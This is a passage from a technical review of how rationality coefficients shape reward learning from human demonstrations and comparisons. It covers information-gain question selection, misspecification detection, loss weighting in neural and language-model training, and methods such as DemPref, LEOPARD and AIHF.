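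In the stronger model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule from their current estimate of the reward, which approaches the truth over time. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each action. If the total error in the person's estimates grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error is ten times smaller after 10,000 choices than after 100. The method needs a known, constant coefficient to fix the scale of the rewards and a known sum of the rewards to fix their zero point. Similar guarantees for predicting the person's eventual Boltzmann behaviour are still conjectural.

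The paper separates noise from ignorance, and the coefficient describes only the noise. A coefficient that rises with experience would fit the newcomer's record better than a constant one, but it would still treat her early errors as random. If she took the motorway for her first month because nobody had told her about the quiet road, her errors on those trips were all in the same direction.

### When a known bias helps

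*Human irrationality* reports that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the bias. It compares them using mutual information, which measures how much the person's complete behaviour would tell the learner about the reward. A perfect planner reveals nothing if every candidate reward function leads to the same best plan, but a biased planner may still act differently under each candidate.

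In a simulated merging task, a car chose its movements by looking three, five or seven steps ahead. With seven, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward function. With three or five, it swerved off the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed. Because the three-step planner's behaviour depended more on its reward function, the learner gained 0.696 nats of information from it, compared with 0.004 from the seven-step planner. The maximum possible was 1.39, since there were four equally likely candidate reward functions. Boltzmann noise can also make behaviour more informative, by revealing how much the options differ in reward.

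The advantage depends on the learner knowing the bias. When Chan, Critch and Dragan treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with a coefficient of 10, the learner could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. That is a severe test of the Boltzmann model, because 10 was a fixed default. A fitted coefficient would often be lower and would limit the overconfidence, though it would not recover the extra information that the bias carries. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting removed most of the regret caused by two simultaneous biases.

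*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a person's bias can be identified from behaviour at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it cannot without further assumptions. Calibration on a known reward is one way to start. Systematic departures from the choices that reward favours show the direction of a bias as well as how much reward the person loses, but a learner discards the direction if it reduces the calibration data to a single coefficient.

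### A low coefficient as a warning sign

The problem can also lie in the learner's reward model. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use the coefficient to detect when a person cares about something the model leaves out. Their robot keeps a joint posterior over $\beta$ and a reward weight vector of length 1. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every set of weights, none of the rewards the robot can represent explains the person's behaviour.

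A robot arm that carries a cup to a table illustrates this. Its reward model has three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available coefficient. From a real person's clumsier demonstration, it inferred the right weights and a fairly high coefficient. A third demonstration perfectly showed how to keep the cup away from the person's body, but the model lacked that feature. The posterior was then spread across all the weights and concentrated on the lowest coefficients. In that case, the robot can stop and ask, or carry on as if the person had given no input.

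Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may not appear when a feature is missing. A flexible reward model may fit a few demonstrations fairly well without the feature and treat the remaining error as slight noise. More varied input would eventually reveal the problem. False alarms are also possible, because a bad joystick, a false belief about the dynamics or carelessness also lowers the coefficient.

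Calibration can help tell these causes apart. If a driver's demonstrations give a coefficient of 5 when she follows an assigned reward and 0.5 when she pursues her own, she can evidently control the car and plan a route. A missing feature is then the more likely explanation, unless she takes more care over assigned goals. A missing feature calls for a better reward model instead of a lower $\beta_D$. If both coefficients are low, the demonstrations themselves are unreliable.

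## Choosing whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison

A learner can often choose what to ask for next, such as another drive to the office or a comparison of two routes. The coefficients affect this choice because they determine how much information the learner expects from each kind of question.

### Information gain

The usual criterion for choosing a question is *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward after an answer. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of the learner's belief, here in bits. Two equally likely reward functions amount to one bit. For a question $x$, an answer $c$ and reward weights $\theta$, the information gain is

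$$I(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(\theta \mid c, x)\big] = H(c \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(c \mid \theta, x)\big]$$

The second form is easier to compute, since it needs only the current belief and the choice model. Bıyık and colleagues interpret the first term as the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second as the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function. A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer.

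The coefficient largely determines the second term. Suppose the navigation app still gives "hurry" and "calm" a probability of one half each, and asks the driver to choose between the motorway and the quiet road. Her answer provides 0.002 bits of information at $\beta_C = 0.1$, 0.16 bits at 1 and 0.94 bits at 5. Bıyık and colleagues give an example of what happens when a learner ignores human error. If a car has only narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour, it could halve the range by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better. With an infinite coefficient, the answer would provide a full bit, but a real person could hardly tell the two speeds apart.

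An older criterion, *volume removal*, has a related flaw. It favours questions whose answers the learner finds equally likely, without subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this criterion, although the answer reveals nothing. Information gain gives that question a value of zero. In their user studies, people also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

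The coefficient is used again after the answer arrives, in the likelihood that updates the belief. The information gain equals the average rise in the log-probability of the true reward function if the choice model is right, but may not if the model is wrong. Suppose the app assumes $\beta_C = 5$ but the driver's true coefficient is 1. The app expects to gain 0.94 bits from her answer, but the log-probability of her true reward function falls by 0.95 bits on average, because the 27% of answers that are mistakes lower it by more in total than the correct answers raise it. With the right coefficient, the same answers would have raised it by 0.16 bits on average.

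### The case for demonstrations first

Jeon and colleagues proposed using information gain to choose between types of feedback, and tested a simplified version in simulation. Their learner had to find the reward weights for three colour features in 25-by-25 grid worlds. At each of ten steps, it could request a demonstration between a chosen start and goal, or a comparison of two trajectories. On average across 50 true reward functions, demonstrations were the better choice at first and comparisons were better later. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer steps than comparisons alone.

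The general formula in their paper allows any coefficient, but the experiment treated every answer as a hard constraint, which is equivalent to giving both demonstrations and comparisons an infinite coefficient. The learner picked whichever question should leave the fewest candidate reward functions. It judged a comparison by its worst possible answer and a demonstration by its average result, which somewhat favours demonstrations when no comparison splits the candidates evenly. The experiment therefore shows a good order for asking questions when the person never errs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* relies on the same assumption when it finds that five demonstrations narrow the reward more than five comparisons.

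Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations first and then comparisons, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, on the grounds that comparisons are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. The robot updates its belief from the demonstrations, which have their own coefficient $\beta_D$. It then uses that belief as the prior for a series of comparisons that it chooses itself.

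In simulations by Palan and colleagues, DemPref learned from one demonstration and ten comparisons. A learner without the demonstration needed 30 comparisons to reach the same accuracy in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm called Fetch. Accuracy was measured by how closely the learned weights pointed in the direction of the true ones.

Starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are harder to give. In a later paper that includes the same experiment, Bıyık and colleagues give $\beta_D = 0.02$ as the default for all tasks, while the comparison model has an implicit coefficient of 1. DemPref's initial belief depends only on $\beta_D$ times the summed features of the demonstrations, so three similar demonstrations at 0.02 have the same effect as one at 0.06. A lower $\beta_D$ for the Fetch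 task might have prevented the slowdown, but the experiment did not vary it.

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch robot in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People judged the robot better at the task after the second kind of training ($p = 0.02$). Many had struggled to steer the arm. In several cases, the robot trained on demonstrations alone had learned to put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it did not reach for its goal. The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it does not show which should come first, since nobody trained a robot with comparisons alone or in the reverse order.

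### What Theorem 2 establishes

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come first. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen without them. Leaving the questions themselves out of the notation, their argument is

$$I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; q^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; \tilde q \mid D) \;=\; I(\theta; \tilde q, D)$$

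The left side is the total information when the demonstrations come first, and the right side is the total when they come last. The demonstrations contribute $I(\theta; D)$ to both sides, but the questions differ. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can ask about whatever they left unclear. Otherwise, it may ask about something they would have settled anyway.

This result concerns the order of passive and active data. It assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations at any point, and that the robot chooses only the comparisons. If the app instead had a fixed log of old comparisons and could choose where the driver's next demonstration started, the same argument would put the comparisons first. Bıyık and colleagues say that the argument extends to passive and active sources in general, and that the best order of several active sources may depend on how informative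 and how burdensome each is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to request a demonstration instead of a comparison when the learner could request either.

The inequality is also less certain to hold for a series of questions than for one. DemPref chooses each question greedily, considering only the next answer. The first question chosen after the demonstrations is at least as informative as any other, but a greedy series can be worse than one chosen another way. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that greedy information gain has no guarantee against this. The inequality also depends on $\beta_D$ being right. If the robot trusts a demonstration too much, it can become certain about the wrong things and ask about something else instead.

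Bıyık and colleagues tested whether to ask for a demonstration before or after comparisons in four simulated tasks, with 15 comparisons and 100 random reward functions per task. They used only one demonstration because, with more, the order made very little difference. It was the best trajectory available for the simulated person, so they raised $\beta_D$ to 0.2. Accuracy was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the difference was small. Leaving the demonstration out reduced accuracy much more, especially in the first few questions.

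### When a comparison is worth more

Ghosal and colleagues let the learner choose its questions of both kinds, including the starting point of each demonstration. They computed the information gain of the best demonstration and the best comparison in their grid worlds, using the same rationality coefficient for both. Comparisons gave more information when the coefficient was low, and demonstrations gave more when it was high. They conclude that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not a safe general rule.

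This may seem surprising, since a demonstration is a choice from many more options than a comparison is. They explain it with a toy model in which a person cares about only one of $N$ features and wants either as much or as little of it as possible, which makes $2N$ candidate reward functions. Each feature and direction has one extreme option and $K$ mild ones. An extreme option is worth $R_1$ to someone who wants that direction and $-R_1$ to someone who wants the opposite. A mild option is worth $R_2$ or $-R_2$ in the same way. Options that concern a feature the person doesn't care about are all worth $R_3$, where $R_1 > R_2 > R_3 > 0$.

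In a demonstration, the person chooses from all $2N(K+1)$ options, while in a comparison they choose between only two of them. The table gives results for two features and nine mild options per direction, with $R_1 = 1$, $R_2 = 0.2$ and $R_3 = 0.1$, so the person has 40 options. The learner starts with two bits of uncertainty.

| Shared coefficient | Chance of demonstrating the best option | Information from a demonstration (bits) | Information from the best comparison (bits) |
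|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.99 | 1.00 |

At a coefficient of 1, the demonstrator usually picks a mild option or one about the wrong feature. Such choices are almost equally likely under all four reward functions, so the learner learns little from them. A comparison between two extreme options rules them out. At a coefficient of 10, the demonstrator almost always picks the best option, which reveals both the feature and the direction, while a comparison can provide at most one bit.

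The number of features also matters. With one feature, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at every coefficient, because the learner already knows which feature to ask about. With more features, each comparison is more likely to concern something the person is indifferent to. Ghosal and colleagues consider only comparisons between the two extremes of one feature, which provide at most $1/N$ bits with $N$ features. At higher coefficients, comparing the extreme options of two different features is better, and provides up to one bit when $N = 2$. The table uses the better kind of comparison at each coefficient, so demonstrations become more informative than comparisons at a higher coefficient than in the original calculation.

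The crossover between 3 and 4 is specific to these numbers. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would move it to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the grid worlds, its position also depends on how the feedback is modelled. Demonstrations are modelled one action at a time and comparisons as choices between whole trajectories, so the same coefficient means something different for each. The toy model doesn't have this difference, since both kinds of feedback are single choices from a list, but the crossover still appears.

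### Wrong coefficients in the question and in the answer

In the toy model, a wrong coefficient can also lead the learner to ask the less informative question. Suppose a person's comparisons have a coefficient of 4 and their demonstrations have a coefficient of only 1, but the learner assumes 4 for both. It expects 0.95 bits from a demonstration and 0.86 from a comparison, so it asks for a demonstration. It would gain only 0.05 bits even if it interpreted the demonstration with the correct coefficient. If it uses a coefficient of 4 instead, the log-probability it assigns to the true reward function falls by 0.21 bits on average.

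Ghosal and colleagues separated these two errors in their grid worlds by simulating four learners. Each chose questions using either the true coefficients or default ones, and interpreted the answers using either set. In the main experiment, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the defaults were all 1.

Using the right coefficients to choose the questions was particularly important here. The default value is too high for the demonstrations, which are close to random, and too low for the comparisons, which are nearly perfect. A learner that knows the true values asks for comparisons. If it then interprets the answers with the default value, it only underestimates their reliability, which does little harm in these grid worlds.

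In the reversed case, the default of 10 was too high for every source, and demonstrations, with a true coefficient of 1, were the most reliable. The coefficients used for interpretation now mattered more. A learner that chose its questions with the default still mostly asked for demonstrations, so it lost little at that step, but it interpreted each demonstration as ten times more reliable than it was.

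In a third set-up that combined the two problems, comparisons were the most reliable source of feedback and the default coefficient was too high for every source. It was very important to choose questions using the right coefficients, and interpreting the feedback with the default also did more damage than in the main experiment.

These cases suggest that the choice of source depends mainly on which one the learner believes is more informative, so an error in the coefficients does no harm at this step if it leaves that ranking unchanged. The same error can still do harm when the learner interprets the feedback, where the danger is overestimating the coefficients. A correct ratio between the coefficients doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the ranking also depends on their overall level. In the toy model, a learner that assumes 10 for both sources when the truth is 1 for both asks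 for a demonstration when it should ask for a comparison.

### The test with real people

Ghosal and colleagues' calibration study with seven people also tested whether fitted coefficients help a learner that chooses which type of feedback to ask for. Each person had given five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner used four of the reward functions to fit the coefficients and the fifth to test them.

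Time pressure made the demonstrations hard. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a circle through the grid while the game ran at six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, the circle kept moving in its last direction. They had at most 25 steps to reach the goal. For the comparisons, they had unlimited time and saw a trace of both trajectories, along with the number of steps each spent on every colour of tile, so they could work out which trajectory was better with simple arithmetic.

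The researchers compared the learned reward under the fitted coefficients with the one under a default of 1:

| Feedback used | $p$-value, fitted against default |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 |
| Comparisons only | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | 0.0001 |

Fitted coefficients gave better results with demonstrations, and even better results with active selection. This is consistent with the simulations, because when the coefficients show that a person demonstrates badly, a learner with active selection can avoid requesting demonstrations, whereas a learner restricted to demonstrations can only give them less weight.

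The small $p$-values overstate how certain this is. The tests treat the 35 trials as independent, but each of the seven participants contributed five, and one person's trials are likely to resemble each other. Even if fitting had helped all seven people, a sign test with one result per person would give $p = 0.016$. Correcting for three tests lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.017, and the result for demonstrations narrowly misses it even with 35 trials. The $p$-value of 0.34 for comparisons means the study did not detect a difference, but with so few people this is weak evidence that there was none.

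The design also widened the gap in difficulty between the two sources. All participants gave their 25 demonstrations before their 25 comparisons, so they had already worked with each reward function when they began comparing. The study shows that fitting the coefficients can help when one source is much harder than the other, but not how often everyday tasks have such a gap. It also does not account for the effort of fitting, which used 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons per person, several times as many as the learner needed for the reward itself. That effort is worthwhile only if the learner can reuse the coefficients for many later rewards.

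### A coefficient for each feature in each question

A person who demonstrates one feature well may neglect another, so the best question may depend on the feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own coefficient in each question. If $\beta_{i,l}$ is the coefficient of feature $l$ in question $i$, the probability of choosing trajectory $A$ over $B$ is

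$$P(A) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_{i,l}\,\theta_l\,\phi_l(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_{i,l}\,\theta_l\,\phi_l(A)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_l \beta_{i,l}\,\theta_l\,\phi_l(B)\big)}$$

A coefficient of zero means the person ignores the feature when answering. The learner uses the same coefficients to choose the question by information gain and to interpret the answer.

The method starts from demonstrations, as DemPref does. A statistical test identifies features the person demonstrated poorly, and a language model flags features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It discards what it inferred about the poorly demonstrated features, which is roughly equivalent to setting $\beta_D$ to zero for them. Choosing comparisons by information gain then automatically targets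 these features, because the robot is most uncertain about them. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In that case, it sets the coefficients of all other features to zero.

The learner assumes these coefficients and could not estimate them from the answers alone. If the driver seems to put little weight on calm, she may care little about it or she may have paid little attention to it. A learner that had to estimate a separate coefficient for each feature could not tell which, so it could not determine any of the trade-offs between features or the overall scale of the reward.

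Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated person neglected one or two of the relevant ones in ten demonstrations. The baseline kept the full belief from the demonstrations and chose comparisons by information gain, much like DemPref. On average, the new method did 13.0% better after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. It also learned faster than a method that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the misleading belief from the demonstrations, so discarding what the demonstrations implied about those features helped beyond asking better questions.

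Asking people to focus had mixed results in simulation. When the person had neglected only one feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. Answers about only the neglected feature don't show how to trade it off against the others. As its estimated weight grew, the limit on the weight vector's length forced the other weights to shrink.

In a study with 12 people, by contrast, both the corrected belief and the request to focus improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and the two together helped most. The participants gave no demonstrations. The robot started with simulated ones and with correct information about which feature those demonstrations neglected, so the study did not test what happens when that information is wrong.

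Another risk of asking people to focus on one feature is that they may not fully comply. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. Suppose the app asks the driver to attend only to calm, and shows her one route that is calmer by one unit and another that is faster by three. If she still weighs both features equally, at a weight and coefficient of 1, she picks the faster route 88% of the time, and the app infers that she dislikes calm. The app's choice of question won't prevent this error, because under a model that gives time a coefficient of zero, showing her routes of equal length has no advantage.

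### The cost of asking

Information gain doesn't measure how much effort an answer takes. Jeon and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for effort from the gain of each kind of feedback. Bıyık and colleagues do this for individual comparisons, and prove that the robot should stop asking as soon as the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. Since the estimated gain depends on the rationality coefficient, a learner that overestimates the coefficient can become confident and stop asking too early. Ghosal and colleagues left effort out of their experiments and leave it to future work.

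Demonstrations can take much more physical effort than comparisons. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings for comparisons in their study with ratings from an earlier study, in which 12 other people gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

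Even when a person is very reliable, a demonstration may not be worth the extra effort. In the toy model with a rationality coefficient of 10, a demonstration provides twice as much information as a comparison. Two well-chosen comparisons identify the reward function about as surely as one demonstration, so comparisons are the better choice if a demonstration takes more than twice the effort of one comparison.

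## Loss weights, data counts and temperatures in neural and language-model training

Engineers who train a neural reward model or a language model on both demonstrations and comparisons rarely write down $\beta_D$ or $\beta_C$. The balance between the two sources then depends on programming choices, such as whether the code sums or averages the losses.

### Sums, averages and batches

A neural network learns by minimising a *loss*, which here is the negative log-likelihood of the data. Adding up the losses of all items gives the negative log of the joint likelihood, so a source with ten times as much data has ten times the influence. Many programs instead average the loss separately over demonstrations and comparisons, then add the two averages.

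For example, suppose A is better than B by 1 and a person has a coefficient of 1 in both sources, so they should choose A 73% of the time. They choose it in 730 of 1,000 demonstrations but, by bad luck, in only 65 of 100 comparisons. A learner that knows both coefficients gets these estimates:

| Loss | Fitted share of A | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all 1,100 choices | 72.3% | 0.96 |
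| Average over each source, then add | 69% | 0.80 |

Averaging cancels the effect of having ten times as many demonstrations as comparisons, so each comparison counts as much as ten demonstrations. It would count as much as 100 if the person gave 10,000 demonstrations. In this example, this weighting wastes most of the data, because the second estimate is only about as precise as one from 364 equally weighted choices.

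Networks usually train on small random batches, and the mix of sources within a batch also affects how much each source counts. Shuffling both sources together makes demonstrations about ten elevenths of each batch, which matches summing the loss over all items. Drawing half of each batch from each source instead matches averaging each source's loss separately. In general, an item's loss weight is proportional to its source's share of the batch divided by the number of items in that source.

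The optimiser can also cancel a loss weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so if each source has its own Adam optimiser, multiplying one source's loss by ten changes very little.

In language-model training, response length also affects the balance between demonstrations and comparisons. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is a sum over its tokens (words and word pieces), while a comparison contributes a single term however long the two responses are. A program that averages the loss over the tokens of a 200-token demonstration therefore gives it a loss weight of 1/200 relative to a comparison. Averaging the reward per step, by contrast, changes the rationality coefficient.

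### Stopping early

Training often ends before the network has fully fitted the data, which favours the sources it fits fastest. In the earlier example, the driver's trips varied only in time and her comparisons only in calm. She took the faster route in 60% of trips and chose the calmer one in 90% of comparisons. Her true weights for time and calm were both 2.20, and her rationality coefficients were 0.1845 for trips and 1 for comparisons.

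Suppose the app uses the right coefficients, averages the loss over each source, and trains both weights from zero by plain gradient descent with small steps. The first gradient is $0.1845 \times (0.60 - 0.50) = 0.018$ for time and $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$ for calm. When the weight for calm has reached 1.98, or 90% of its final value, the weight for time has reached only 0.32. If training stopped there, the app would value calm six times as highly as time, although the driver values them equally. With both coefficients wrongly set to 1, it would value calm about five times as highly at the same point, so the correct coefficients would give a slightly worse answer.

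The weight for time takes about 15 times as long as the weight for calm to get within 10% of its final value. A low coefficient slows learning because it reduces both the gradient and the curvature of the loss. A loss weight on the demonstrations would speed up learning about time. It would not change the final weights in this example, because the two sources share no features, but it would change the trade-off if training stopped early.

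### How LEOPARD balances its data

Brown and colleagues deal with data counts and lengths explicitly in LEOPARD, published in August 2025. The method trains a neural reward model on comparisons and demonstrations, including rankings of the demonstrations and examples of what not to do. Each item has its own coefficient in the likelihood.

The program draws a batch from each source independently. It divides each source's batch loss by the size of the batch, measured as the number of items times their length, and then multiplies the result by the source's share of all the data, measured the same way. If all items in a source are equally long, the lengths cancel, so this weighting does not favour long demonstrations.

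In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, demonstrations last 1,000 steps and the compared fragments last 32. Suppose there are 10 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, and each batch contains 5 demonstrations and 50 comparisons. The demonstrations' batch loss is divided by 5,000 and multiplied by 10,000/42,000, while the comparisons' batch loss is divided by 1,600 and multiplied by 32,000/42,000. Each comparison in the batch then counts ten times as much as each demonstration, which correctly compensates for the batch containing half of the demonstrations but only a twentieth of the comparisons. Over many batches, every item counts equally, as in the joint likelihood.

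The learning agent's own trajectories, which are plentiful, are an exception. When they serve as examples that are better than a failed demonstration, the program bases their weight on the size of another source.

Two other features of the training can still shift the balance. One is a penalty on changes in reward from step to step. It discourages large rewards, so the overall level of the coefficients matters as well as their ratio. The other is the stopping rule, which ends a round of reward training once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. Brown and colleagues observe that demonstrations are easy to separate from the agent's behaviour, while comparisons take longer to fit. The total loss could therefore level off while the fit to the comparisons was still improving.

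In simulations where half the feedback budget went to demonstrations and half to comparisons, LEOPARD did much better than two existing methods. One, AILP, combines a comparison loss with adversarial imitation, in which the learner is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. The other learns a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then refines it with comparisons. The table gives the average final reward over 16 runs, using each baseline's best training setting.

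| Environment | LEOPARD | AILP | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

These results show that LEOPARD combines sources well, but no experiment varied the coefficients or the loss weights while keeping everything else the same. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use.

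The benefit of mixing sources was less clear. When LEOPARD used its whole budget for demonstrations, it scored 5,020 in Half Cheetah, 580 in Cliff Walking, −34 in Lunar Lander and 3,000 in Ant. The mixture scored higher in two environments and lower in the other two, but none of the differences reached two standard errors. In Cliff Walking, the mixture did score much higher than comparisons alone, which scored −252.

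### Combining separate reward models

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a separate network on each of six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a reward to a group of similar steps, and comparisons of such groups. It combines the networks' predictions only after they are trained. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is the average of the six predictions.

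The networks' outputs have different scales. The rating network learns step rewards that add up to a score between 1 and 10 for a segment of up to 50 steps, so a middling step is worth about 0.1. The description network predicts the reward of a single step directly. The comparison network's scale depends partly on when training stops, because larger rewards always fit better when the labels contain no mistakes. Unless the program rescales the outputs before averaging them, these differences act as arbitrary weights.

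Training one network on all six types would not remove the problem, because the loss functions also contain assumptions about noise. Squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of normally distributed errors with a variance of one half. Adding it unweighted to a comparison loss would therefore mean assuming that rating errors have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

A second version gives less weight to uncertain predictions. It measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of predictions across an ensemble of models trained on the same type of feedback. If the weight is one divided by this standard deviation, the arbitrary scale of a network's rewards no longer affects its influence relative to the others. But the standard deviation does not measure the person's reliability, because it tends to shrink as data accumulate, even if the person makes the same mistake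 every time.

The combined model matched the best single feedback type in Half Cheetah. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than the average of the single types. The paper suggests that poorly calibrated uncertainty may be partly responsible, and reports preliminary evidence that combining a selection of the six feedback types works better than combining all of them.

### A KL penalty as a model of the demonstrator

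Training a language model on demonstrations usually means *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. The resulting model often becomes the *reference model* for reinforcement learning, which seeks a higher reward but penalises departures from the reference. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

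$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ is the weight of this penalty. Most language-model papers write $\tau$ as $\beta$, although it is a temperature.

To find the best policy, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero:

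$$r(x,y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \tau + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y')/\tau\big)}$$

The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also uses this formula as a model of human choice. If a demonstrator chooses responses this way, the formula gives the likelihood of the demonstration, and $\beta_D = 1/\tau$.

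Unlike the plain Boltzmann rule, the model includes the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A writer with a coefficient of zero would therefore write like the reference model instead of picking every string of tokens with equal probability. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second has a reward 0.5 higher. The writer chooses the second response 15% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 94% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$.

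The reference factor also makes the large choice set manageable. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows $128{,}000^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens. If one of them were good and the rest worthless, the product of the coefficient and the reward gap would have to be about 1,176 for a plain Boltzmann writer to write the good one half the time. If the reference model gives that response a probability of $e^{-100}$, an average of 37% per token, the product needs to be only about 100.

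In this approach, $\tau$ sets both how far training may move the model from the reference and how closely demonstrators are assumed to follow the reward. An engineer who raises $\tau$ to keep the model stable therefore also assumes that the demonstrators are less reliable. With demonstrations alone and unrestricted rewards, raising $\tau$ makes no difference to the policy, which depends only on $r/\tau$.

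The temperature does matter if the rewards have a fixed range. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learn a reward function from demonstrations by using this policy as the model of the demonstrator. In one of their examples, the reference model finds three responses equally likely, the only demonstration shows the third, and rewards must lie between 0 and $R$. The best-fitting policy gives the third response a probability of

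$$\frac{e^{R/\tau}}{e^{R/\tau}+2}$$

With $R = 1$, this is 58% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.99% at $\tau = 0.1$. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, run to completion, would put all the probability on the demonstrated response.

Some algorithms rescale the reward again when they train the final policy. Zeng and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the learned reward then has no effect. The KL penalty is weighted against these standardised rewards, so the inverse of its weight is no longer a coefficient for the learned reward function.

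### The relative coefficient in AIHF

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both sources to train one reward model. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

$$w_1 L_1 + L_2$$

where $L_1$ is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $L_2$ is that of the comparisons, and $w_1$ is a loss weight. The program alternates between improving the reward model and training a policy on the current reward.

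The derivation starts with a single choice model for both sources. The KL-penalised policy gives the demonstration likelihood, and restricting the choice to two responses gives the comparison likelihood. With a uniform reference, the second step should give

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\tau\big)}$$

However, the paper drops the $1/\tau$ at this step. The demonstrations therefore have a coefficient of $1/\tau$ and the comparisons have a coefficient of 1, so the relative coefficient is

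$$\frac{\beta_D}{\beta_C} = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 would lead people to pick the better response in 55% of comparisons but to demonstrate it 88% of the time, if those were the only two options. The factor $1/\tau$ does appear in an earlier equation in the paper and in an example in its appendix, and including it would make the relative coefficient 1. Zeng and colleagues also derive the comparison model with $1/\tau$ in their 2026 tutorial and then drop it.

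The AIHF training algorithm omits another $1/\tau$. The paper's appendix shows that the gradient of $L_1$ is $1/\tau$ times the difference between the reward gradient's average over demonstrations and its average over the policy's own responses, but the main lemma and the algorithm leave out the $1/\tau$. The policy still uses $\tau$, so the relative coefficient remains $1/\tau$, but the demonstrations' effective loss weight becomes $\tau w_1$. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* keeps the factor in its reward update.

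### Averaging by effective data counts

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of joint training with a case that can be solved exactly. Here they weight each average log-likelihood by the number of items and keep $1/\tau$ in both choice models, which amounts to the joint likelihood with equal coefficients. With two possible responses, A and B, the joint policy's probability of A is

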